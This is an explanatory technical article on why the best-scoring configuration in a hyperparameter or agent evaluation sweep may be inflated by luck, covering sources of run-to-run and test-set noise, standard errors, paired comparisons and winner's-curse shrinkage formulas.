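# Noise in single-run model evaluation: why the best-scoring configuration may be an outlier and how to check it

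## What a single run measures

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model does well on a set of examples. People choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins. These include the size of the model, the number of examples it processes at a time, and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step may move the parameters. Hyperparameter tuning means trying different settings and keeping the ones that score best. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes tuning as a pair of nested loops. The inner loop fits the parameters, and the outer loop adjusts the hyperparameters to improve an estimate of how the fitted model will do on new data.

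The outer loop scores every setting it tries, and those scores are noisy. A model trained and tested twice with identical settings will usually get two different scores. The highest score among many settings tried once each therefore reflects some good luck as well as the quality of the settings. Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse, the name Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

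### Configurations, runs and seeds

A configuration is one complete choice of settings. For language models, it often includes many settings outside training, such as the wording of the prompt or the scaffold (the surrounding program that lets a model call tools and work in several steps). Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a widely used tuning guide, uses "trial" for each configuration under test, "study" for a planned batch of trials, and "search space" for the range of values the trials come from.

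Programs increasingly do the searching. Fortune (2026) described the "Karpathy Loop", named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent edits a single file to improve a single metric, with a fixed time for each experiment. Such a loop can try many configurations, and noise matters more as the number grows. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that testing each change on one seed would credit about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

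A run is one execution of a configuration, from its random start to a measured score. Training usually begins from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, and a trained language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Using the same seed for every configuration makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it also reproduces the luck in them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a coding agent's score still varies even when the model always picks the most likely next word.

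How much a new seed changes a score depends a good deal on what the seed controls. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 Greek test items. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, almost 90% of the results moved by less than a point between seeds, but those seeds changed only how already trained models sampled their answers.

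The data come in three portions: training data for fitting the parameters, validation data for comparing configurations, and test data, left untouched until the end, for estimating how the chosen configuration will perform afterwards. People often run a search directly on a benchmark's "test" questions, which makes those questions validation data despite their name. Held-out data are the items that played no part in choosing the configuration.

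### The score as a sum of two parts

The standard way to write down a noisy measurement is

y = f(x) + e

A single run gives a score y = f(x) + e, where x is the configuration, f(x) is its expected score, and e is the noise. The expected score is the average that x would get over all seeds and all test items of the kind in question. We can observe only y. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) uses this form for hyperparameter tuning because repeated training with the same hyperparameters can give different validation results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a similar form for language models that rewrite their own instructions. Their f is the probability that the model, given a certain instruction, answers a randomly drawn task correctly, and the gain that a rewrite shows on a small set of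 tasks is its true gain plus an error.

Defining f(x) over "all test items of the kind in question" is a choice about what to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed list of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the larger universe of similar questions. f(x) is a generalized accuracy, the more common interest, and is relevant to anyone who means to use the model on questions outside the benchmark. Chance in which questions made the list affects estimates of generalized accuracy but can be ignored when measuring benchmark accuracy. So e has two components. Run-to-run noise is the variation between runs of one configuration on the same items, and test-set noise is the variation that comes from which items happened to be on the test.

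For a configuration picked before anyone has seen a score, e is zero on average because f(x) is defined as the average of y. This is no longer true for a configuration picked because its score was high, since a high score is more likely to come with a positive e than a negative one.

Three ideas from statistics describe how large e tends to be. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains them with an example in which researchers measure the blood sugar of 36 people and find an average of 106 mg/dL. The standard deviation, which describes how widely individual values scatter around the average, is 30 mg/dL. If the values follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the average. Roughly 34 of the 36 people should therefore fall between 46 and 166 mg/dL.

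If the researchers repeated the study with 36 other people, the new average would not be exactly 106. The standard error is the standard deviation of the averages they would get over many such repeats. They can calculate it without repeating the study by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results by the square root of the number of people, which gives 30/√36 = 5. They can be 95% confident that the population's true average lies between 96 and 116.

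A test score is an average of 1s and 0s, one for each question. Its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes four times as many questions. The same rule applies to runs, so the average of four runs with new seeds has half the run-to-run noise of a single run. But a longer test cannot replace additional runs, because the effect of a lucky start to training stays in the model however many questions it answers.

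For the same reason, an error bar calculated from the right and wrong answers of a single run is too narrow to show how much the score would vary with retraining. Kirouane and Petrocheilos make this complaint about papers that report one number per configuration. Google's guide adds that two models with identical hyperparameters and different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount. A significance test on the questions may therefore correctly detect that one trained model is better than the other without showing which configuration to use.

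A bell curve fits test-set noise well, because averages over many questions tend towards one. Run-to-run noise need not follow a bell curve, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their own three scores more as an occasional failure than as symmetric variation.

### The claim about the empirical best

The idea that one can inspect a finished search to find out whether its winner was a fluke appears in Claesen and De Moor (2015), a short overview of tuning as an optimisation problem. *Hyperparameter Search in Machine Learning* notes that the objective often has a random component, which may come from the learning algorithm or from estimating performance on a finite sample. Techniques for reducing this randomness exist, but they typically require far more computation for every evaluation.

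According to the second paragraph, the best configuration found in a set of evaluations, the "empirical best", is therefore not necessarily the true optimum. The paper minimises a loss, but for an accuracy score the empirical best is the configuration with the highest measured score and the true optimum is the one with the highest expected score. Many search methods try lots of configurations close to the best one so far. If they have sampled that region densely, a later analysis can determine whether the empirical best was an outlier, "for instance by assuming Lipschitz continuity or smoothness".

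Lipschitz continuity limits how much the expected score can change per unit of distance between two configurations. Smoothness means, loosely, that similar configurations perform similarly. Under either assumption, the scores of nearby configurations are evidence about the best-scoring one. If a learning rate scores 84% and the rates just above and below it score around 81%, luck is a likelier explanation than a narrow spike in expected score.

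The paper gives no procedure or experiment. It doesn't specify what density is enough, where the Lipschitz limit should come from, or how far above its neighbours a winner must score to count as an outlier. Its claim that one can "determine" the answer afterwards depends on these missing details. The warning itself is uncontroversial. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), on tuning for reinforcement learning, also warns that the best setting observed in a random search may not be the best on average.

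### An overstated score and a wrong choice

In their paragraph, Claesen and De Moor also shift from asking whether the winner is the true optimum, which concerns the choice of configuration, to asking whether it is an outlier, which concerns its score. The winner's overstatement is its measured score minus its expected score, and a winner with a large overstatement can still be the right configuration to pick.

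Three hypothetical searches over the same three configurations show how the configuration that scores highest can differ from the one with the highest expected score. Configuration A has an expected score of 82.0, B of 81.0 and C of 80.0, and only the noise differs between searches.

| Search | A measured | B measured | C measured | Winner | Overstatement | Points lost by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
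| 1 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 79.5 | A | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 | B | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 79.0 | B | 0 | 1.0 |

In search 1, the best configuration, A, wins, but its score of 84.0 is two points too high. Publishing that score as A's accuracy would be a mistake, though deploying A is still the right choice. In search 2, the winner's score is too high and another configuration is better. In search 3, the winner's score is exactly right, but B won only because A, the better configuration, scored low by chance.

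Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the separation exact for A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different versions of something to random groups of people and keeps the best. They define the overstatement as above, and they define regret as the expected score of the truly best option minus the expected score of the chosen one, which is the last column of the table. A third quantity, the winner's measured score minus the expected score of the truly best option, ties them together:

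overstatement = (winner's measured score − best expected score) + regret

In search 2, that is 2.5 = 1.5 + 1.0. Regret depends only on which option the experimenter picked, not on its estimated score. Subtracting two points from a winner's score to allow for luck therefore makes the published number more realistic but does not change the regret, unless the correction also changes which option comes first. In simulations, the best method depended on the goal. When the options differed only slightly, cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value, but uncorrected averages were better for choosing an option. When all the options were equally good, the choice did not matter, though the winning average was still too high.

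Cawley and Talbot had reached a similar conclusion in machine learning. A criterion for choosing hyperparameters can be badly biased and still choose well, as long as it peaks at the right settings. If a test's easy questions raise every configuration's score by three points, all the scores are wrong but the ranking is unchanged. Variance leads to bad choices because random fluctuations move the peak. In one experiment, they tuned a classifier on 100 different random validation sets of only 64 examples each. The chosen settings normally performed well, with some clear exceptions, but the validation error of those settings was so strongly biased that Cawley and Talbot ruled it out as an estimate of performance.

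Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) argue in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that the gap between validation and test performance is not central to tuning, because validation scores are only used to rank configurations. That is reasonable if the goal is just to find a good model, but less so if the winning score is reported on a leaderboard or used to decide whether the model is accurate enough to deploy.

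### Thirty learning rates

Suppose an engineer trains the same model once at each of 30 learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, with each rate about 1.27 times the one before. The 30 trained models all answer the same 1,000 test questions. The average score over the sweep is 81.0%. The winner, the configuration with the highest measured score, gets 84.0%, or 840 questions right.

The score of 84.0 is not enough to work out how much comes from f(x) and how much from e. The winning rate may have an expected score of 84% and have had an ordinary run, or an expected score of 81% and have had a very lucky one, or something in between. The sweep average is more reliable than any single score because independent run-to-run noise mostly cancels over 30 runs. However, luck in which questions made the test will not cancel if it helped all 30 models alike.

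The sweep gives 30 equations of the form y = f(x) + e, with 30 known scores and 60 unknowns, since each run has its own expected score f(x) and noise e. The 30 scores alone can't determine these unknowns. One possible addition is an assumption that relates the expected scores of neighbouring learning rates, which is what Claesen and De Moor had in mind. The other is more data, because a second run of the best-scoring configuration has a new e but the same f(x).

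## Where the noise comes from and how large it is

A second run of a configuration changes only some of the sources of noise. If the engineer retrains the winning model with a new seed and tests it on the same 1,000 questions, the random start changes, but any advantage that came from those particular questions remains. What a repeat can reveal therefore depends on where the noise e comes from.

### Training

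For a neural network, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs with the same settings but different seeds therefore produce different models, which get different questions wrong. Many training methods deliberately add more randomness. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, and data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping an image. A single seed often controls all these sources of randomness.

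The way the data is split also adds noise. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of the training seed and the data split for neural networks and several kinds of decision-tree model on four data sets. With every seed held constant, 50 repeated training runs on ordinary processors gave identical results. The researchers then tried 50 training seeds on one split, and 50 random splits with one training seed. Results varied more across splits than across training seeds in all 20 combinations of algorithm and data set. When a neural network predicted bike rentals, its error varied over a range of 0.0098 across training seeds and 0.0260 across splits. For XGBoost, a popular tree method, the ranges were 0.0037 and 0.0178.

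Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had already found the same order of importance in deep learning. On five tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of a sentence, they varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Changing the data moved the scores most. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation), about the same as changing the data order. They also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, and randomness in the search added about as much variance as the starting weights. The sources interact, so their separate variances do not add up to the total.

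Results from fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new examples, can look quite different. In the three Greek runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the seed controlled only the random initial values of the newly added weights and the order of the examples, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. The paper estimates the sampling error from using 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and calls the training variation roughly twice as large. That ratio compares the gap between the best and worst runs with the margin on one side of a single score. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times that.

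Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for theirs, so the noise could be anywhere from moderate to huge. The bad run's results are perhaps more informative, because they show that a new seed changed the model's behaviour on a whole group of questions at once. That run scored 35.6 on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two, and failed to write its final answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3%.

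The older finding about data splits and the newer one about seeds are compatible, because Bouthillier and colleagues resampled both the training and the test examples, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept their training examples fixed. How the two sources of noise compare also depends on the size of the test, since a longer test reduces only the noise from which questions it includes.

### Averaging over splits

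The simplest way to get a validation score is to hold out part of the data, say a random fifth, train each configuration on the rest, and score it on the held-out part. This takes one training run per configuration, but the score depends on which examples were held out.

In k-fold cross-validation, the tuner divides the data into k equal parts, often five or ten, and trains the configuration k times, each time holding out a different part for validation. The configuration's score is the average of the k scores. Every example is used for validation once, so the score doesn't depend on a single part that may happen to be easy. The k scores are not independent, though. With five folds, any two training sets share three of their four parts, so the average is noisier than an average of five independent scores would be.

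The split into k parts is random, so repeated cross-validation reshuffles the data, splits it again, and reruns all k trainings as many times as the budget allows. Averaging the results reduces the noise from the split, and also the noise from training seeds if each training uses a new one. It cannot reduce the noise from which examples ended up in the data set, because 50 trainings on 2,000 examples still use the same 2,000 examples.

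Bouthillier and colleagues used a related method, the out-of-bootstrap. They drew a training set at random from the available examples, allowing repeats, and tested on the examples that were not drawn. If the draw is as large as the original set, about 37% of the examples are left for testing. They recommend this method over a fixed test set, but note that people in deep learning usually use only one split because training takes so much compute. Someone who is only choosing a prompt has nothing to train and can score every prompt on all the available questions.

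### Random answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token, a word or piece of a word. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this effect from the luck of the questions. Let x be the model's probability of answering a particular question correctly. If the model answers each of n questions once, then

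variance of the score = (Var(x) + average of x(1 − x)) / n

Var(x) is the variance of x across questions, which matters because another test would have a different mix of easy and hard questions. The term x(1 − x) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is zero for questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, so random answering produces two-thirds of the variance. Asking every question twice and averaging cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, an evaluator can remove the answer noise entirely by using the probability of the correct token as the score.

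Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a way to do this with less compute. In the same example, with true-or-false questions, temperature 0 turns every x above one half into 1 and every x below it into 0. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single random answer before the change, and asking again no longer reduces it. Changing the temperature can also change the expected score, so it amounts to testing a different configuration. One coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

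### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

That agent's scores come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which also found that agents vary from run to run even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides up the sums. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the last digits of one user's calculation depend on how many other people are using the model.

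A change in the last digits of the token scores usually doesn't affect the output. But if two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one comes first, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

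When the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In its speed test, this raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. People who run their own models can therefore get repeatable answers if they accept slower responses, but users of a company's hosted model generally cannot, because they do not control the server.

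These small differences have many chances to grow during an agent's run. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 only delayed the divergence.

In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to add the same feature to Django, a Python package for building websites. Their outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run began to look for a particular piece of code, while the other began to look through the source more generally. As a result, the first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place there, and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code, and succeeded.

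### The agent's environment

An agent on a coding test writes and runs programs on a real machine, so the machine can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 command-line tasks under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system killed any task that exceeded its allotted memory, even for an instant, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than at the strictest setting.

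Only part of that gap is noise in the ordinary sense. Raising the limits to three times the specified resources cut the error rate to 2.1% but left the score about the same, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. Agents were succeeding with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Some models start a statistics task by installing many packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematical code from scratch and stay within the limit. For these tasks, the resource limit changes what the test measures and can favour one agent over another.

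The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in existing software. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they had not measured this. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

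An agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task even when the environment is reset. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restored 23 business applications to the same initial state before every task. Across four models, the best of three attempts still scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

### The finite set of test questions

Test-set noise remains even for a model that always gives the same answers, and its size follows from a short calculation. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn question right. The score on one question averages p. It is 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

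p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of an average of n independent questions is 1/n times as large, and the square root gives the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy of 82% on 1,000 questions is √(0.82 × 0.18/1000) = 0.012, or 1.2 points. With 100 questions it would be 3.8 points, and with 10,000 about 0.4. It is largest for accuracies around 50%, where 1,000 questions give 1.6 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the spread they measured by resampling the data in three classification tasks.

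When a model samples one answer per question, p(1 − p) is the sum of Miller's two terms, so the formula already includes the answer noise. Adding a separate allowance would count that noise twice. The formula does not include noise from training.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and the term is positive if the model tends to get both right or both wrong. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, each passage counts as one question. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. For Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was 0.44 with the simple formula and 1.34, about three times as large,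 with the corrected one.

### Comparing two configurations on the same questions

Suppose the best learning rate in the sweep scored 84.0% and another scored 82.0%. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the variances of the two scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.84 × 0.16/1000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1000), or 1.7 points. But both models answered the same questions. If the test happened to be easy, it was probably easy for both, so some of the luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

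How much disappears depends on how often the models disagree. Questions that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and let D be the difference between the scores. On each question the difference is 1, 0 or −1. Its square averages d, and its own average is D, so its variance is d − D² and

standard error of the difference = √((d − D²)/n)

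If the models disagree on 10% of the 1,000 questions, the higher-scoring model is right on 60 of those 100 and the other on 40. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.10 − 0.0004)/1000), or 1.0 point, instead of the 1.7 points for two separate tests. If the models agreed no more often than chance, they would disagree on about 28% of questions, and the standard error would be 1.7 points again.

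*AUDITFLOW* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind on financial filings. Coding agents checked 100 items with and without a special software environment. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, got 83 right without it and 91 with it. The environment turned ten wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones, and the other 88 results did not change. Here d is 0.12 and D is 0.08, so the standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 4.7 if the two scores had come from separate sets of items. The paper applies McNemar's test, which uses only the twelve results that changed. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split of ten to two or more uneven would occur 3.9% of the time.

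Pairing helps less when the models have little in common. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open-weight models on 1,497 questions from a demanding general knowledge test. The standard error of a difference was about 1.3 points with pairing and 1.6 without. By the formula above, 1.3 points means that two of these models disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Five of the 15 comparisons between models passed a simple significance test, with or without pairing. Models that differ only in their learning rate should agree more often than models from different companies, so pairing should help more when comparing them.

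### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most thorough of these measurements. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each of the six resulting agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. Each agent did ten runs at the temperature its developers recommend and ten at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

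| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

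The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviations, with a median of about 1.5 points, are easier to apply to other evaluations. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and it was higher for four of them. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes agents less consistent, but they give no evidence that it makes them more consistent.

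All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so these figures leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, which scored 34.4%, the single-run formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the total variance. The other half would come from the choice of tasks, and repeating runs on the same 500 would not reduce it.

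Runs with similar total scores can differ on many individual tasks. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tested a language model that controls a simulated robot arm. Three identical runs passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, yet 20 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. The totals stayed close because about as many tasks changed from failure to success between runs as from success to failure.

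The flips also show how far the totals could have moved. Each of the 20 tasks that flipped split two to one across the three runs, so two of the three pairs of runs disagreed on it. Any two runs therefore disagreed on an average of 20 × (2/3)/51, or 26%, of tasks, the figure Yang and Xu give. Half of that, 0.13, is the variance of a single task's result. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a total is √(51 × 0.13), or 2.6 tasks, which is 5 points. Three such totals would typically span about four tasks, so the observed span of one was partly luck and made the test look far more precise than it was.

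In some settings, nearly all the noise comes from the agent. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that no agent had seen. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The standard error from the test data was only about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. But scores from runs of the same combination had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. The agents wrote a different program each time, so a larger test set would have measured each program more precisely but not reduced the variation between programs.

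*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers coding models, gives the mean of four runs for every agent benchmark because infrastructure problems can cause large swings in single-run scores.

### Shared and unshared noise

For a search, it matters whether a piece of luck affects all the configurations or only one. The equation for a single run can show this if it splits the noise in two. For configuration number j,

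y_j = f(x_j) + s + u_j

Here s is the shared noise, which is the same for every configuration, and u_j is the unshared noise, which is specific to run j. In the difference between two scores, s cancels and the two values of u remain. Shared noise, such as the effect of an easy set of test questions, therefore shifts every score without changing the ranking. If unshared noise adds two points to one run's score and nothing to the others, a different configuration may come first.

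Mandujano Reyes similarly describes a model's score on a question as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a question effect and a remainder. The question effects are the same for every model that takes the test, so their average is shared noise that cancels when models are compared. The remainders, which reflect a particular model doing unusually well or badly on a particular question, do not cancel.

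Raste and colleagues found a clear example of shared noise when they trained four algorithms on the bike rental data with every combination of ten splits and ten training seeds. The same three splits gave the lowest errors for all the algorithms, and another split gave the highest for all of them. They therefore recommend comparing algorithms on identical splits. Bouthillier and colleagues object to fixed test sets because the aim is to find out which method is better on the whole population of data, and one test set is only a sample. Both points apply to tuning. Using one split for the whole sweep removes the luck that the configurations share, but not any advantage the split may give one configuration over another. Repeating the runs on the same split will not reveal that advantage.

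Changing a benchmark's questions can also affect the scores of different configurations in largely the same way. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and corrected faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

The next table sorts the sources for a sweep in which every configuration answers the same questions.

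| Source | Shared between configurations? | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | Mostly not | Retraining with new seeds |
| Training and validation split | Largely, if all use the same split | Cross-validation |
| Random answers | No | Answering each question several times |
| Rounding and batch size | No | The same, or software that removes it |
| Agent's environment | Only if limits and load stay the same | Running on several days |
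| Choice of test questions | Largely | More questions |

Giving every configuration the same training seed does not reliably make the seed's effect on the score the same for all of them, since starting weights that suit one learning rate may not suit another.

In the sweep of 30 learning rates, the random choice of test questions contributes a standard error of about 1.2 points. The example treats this error as the same for every run, a mild simplification for models that differ only in learning rate. The error could make the sweep average of 81.0% and the winner's 84.0% both too high or both too low. The example also assumes independent run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The two figures are equal only because of this assumption.

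A value of 1.2 is within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, although they did not retrain their agents between runs. Scattered changes in individual answers would normally produce less noise. If two trainings at the same learning rate disagreed on 10% of the questions at random, their scores would differ by about 1.0 point, which corresponds to 0.7 points of noise in each. The example therefore assumes that a new seed sometimes shifts many answers in the same direction, as it did on the Greek logic questions.

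## Why the highest score is partly luck

An engineer who picks the configuration with the highest score tends to pick one that was also lucky, so over many searches the winner's score is, on average, higher than its true performance.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) contains a short proof that works for any kind of noise, as long as each score is correct on average before selection. Because the winner has the highest measured score, it scores at least as high as the truly best configuration, the one with the highest expected score. The winner's expected score is at most as high as the best configuration's. The winner's measured score therefore overstates its expected score by at least the noise in the best configuration's score. That noise averages zero over many searches, so the average overstatement cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the search finds the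 best configuration every time.

### Configurations of equal quality

Suppose first that the learning rate makes no difference, so every configuration has an expected score of 81.0 and their scores differ only because of noise. With two configurations, the higher score equals the average of the two, which is expected to be 81.0, plus half the gap between them. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high.

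For K configurations, let φ(z) be the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) the probability that a single draw falls below z. Any of the K draws can be the highest. A draw at z is the highest if the other K − 1 all fall below it, which has probability Φ(z)^(K−1). The expected maximum, in noise standard deviations, is therefore

m_K = K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

| Configurations (K) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 1,000 |
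|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum (m_K) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.25 | 3.24 |

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same integral to auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of one item and the highest estimate wins. The winning bidder overpays on average, which is where the phrase "winner's curse" comes from.

With noise of 1.2 points, the best of 30 equally good learning rates would score about 83.5 on average, 2.5 points too high. The engineer's winner scored 84.0, which is 2.5 noise standard deviations above the sweep average. If all 30 learning rates were equally good, at least one would score that high about 17% of the time, so a winner at 84.0 would be a fairly ordinary result.

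### Configurations that really differ

Usually some learning rates are better than others. Let the expected scores vary around their average μ with standard deviation s, and let the unshared noise have standard deviation e. If the two are independent, the variance of the measured scores is s² + e². The reliability is the share of this variance that comes from real differences:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

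If both follow bell curves, a configuration that scored y has, on average, an expected score of

μ + reliability × (y − μ)

If r is the reliability and f is the expected score, subtracting r(y − μ) from the real lead, f − μ, leaves a remainder whose covariance with y is s² − r(s² + e²), which is zero. If f and y are jointly normal, zero covariance means the remainder is independent of y, so it averages zero whatever the value of y. A configuration's expected real lead over the average is therefore only r times its measured lead.

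The same rule holds for the winner. The engineer picks it using only the measured scores, so once all 30 scores are known, knowing which one is highest adds no information about its noise. The winner's score y already reflects the selection effect by being unusually far above μ.

Animal breeders have long used this relationship, which Hu and Tang credit to Jay Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans* (1937) and later genetics textbooks. The breeder's equation is R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. If a farmer breeds only the cows that give the most milk, their daughters inherit just part of the advantage, because some of it came from good feed or a good year.

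Smith and Winkler brought the idea into decision analysis in 2006. There, the options might be investments, and the scores might be an analyst's estimates of their value. They proposed combining each estimate with a prior, a distribution of plausible true values, before comparing the options. When the distributions are bell curves, this gives the shrinkage formula above. Hu and Tang's 2026 version covers candidates whose errors are correlated, as happens when a language model writes several new versions of one instruction and tests them all on the same tasks.

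### The thirty learning rates

Suppose the real differences between learning rates have a standard deviation of s = 0.8 points, and the unshared noise has a standard deviation of e = 1.2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 1.44) = 1.44 points and a reliability of 0.64/2.08 = 0.31. The remaining quantities can be calculated from these values and m_K = 2.04.

| Quantity | Formula | Average over many such sweeps |
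|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead over the sweep average | m_K √(s² + e²) | 2.9 points |
| Winner's true lead | m_K s² / √(s² + e²) | 0.9 points |
| Overstatement | m_K e² / √(s² + e²) | 2.0 points |
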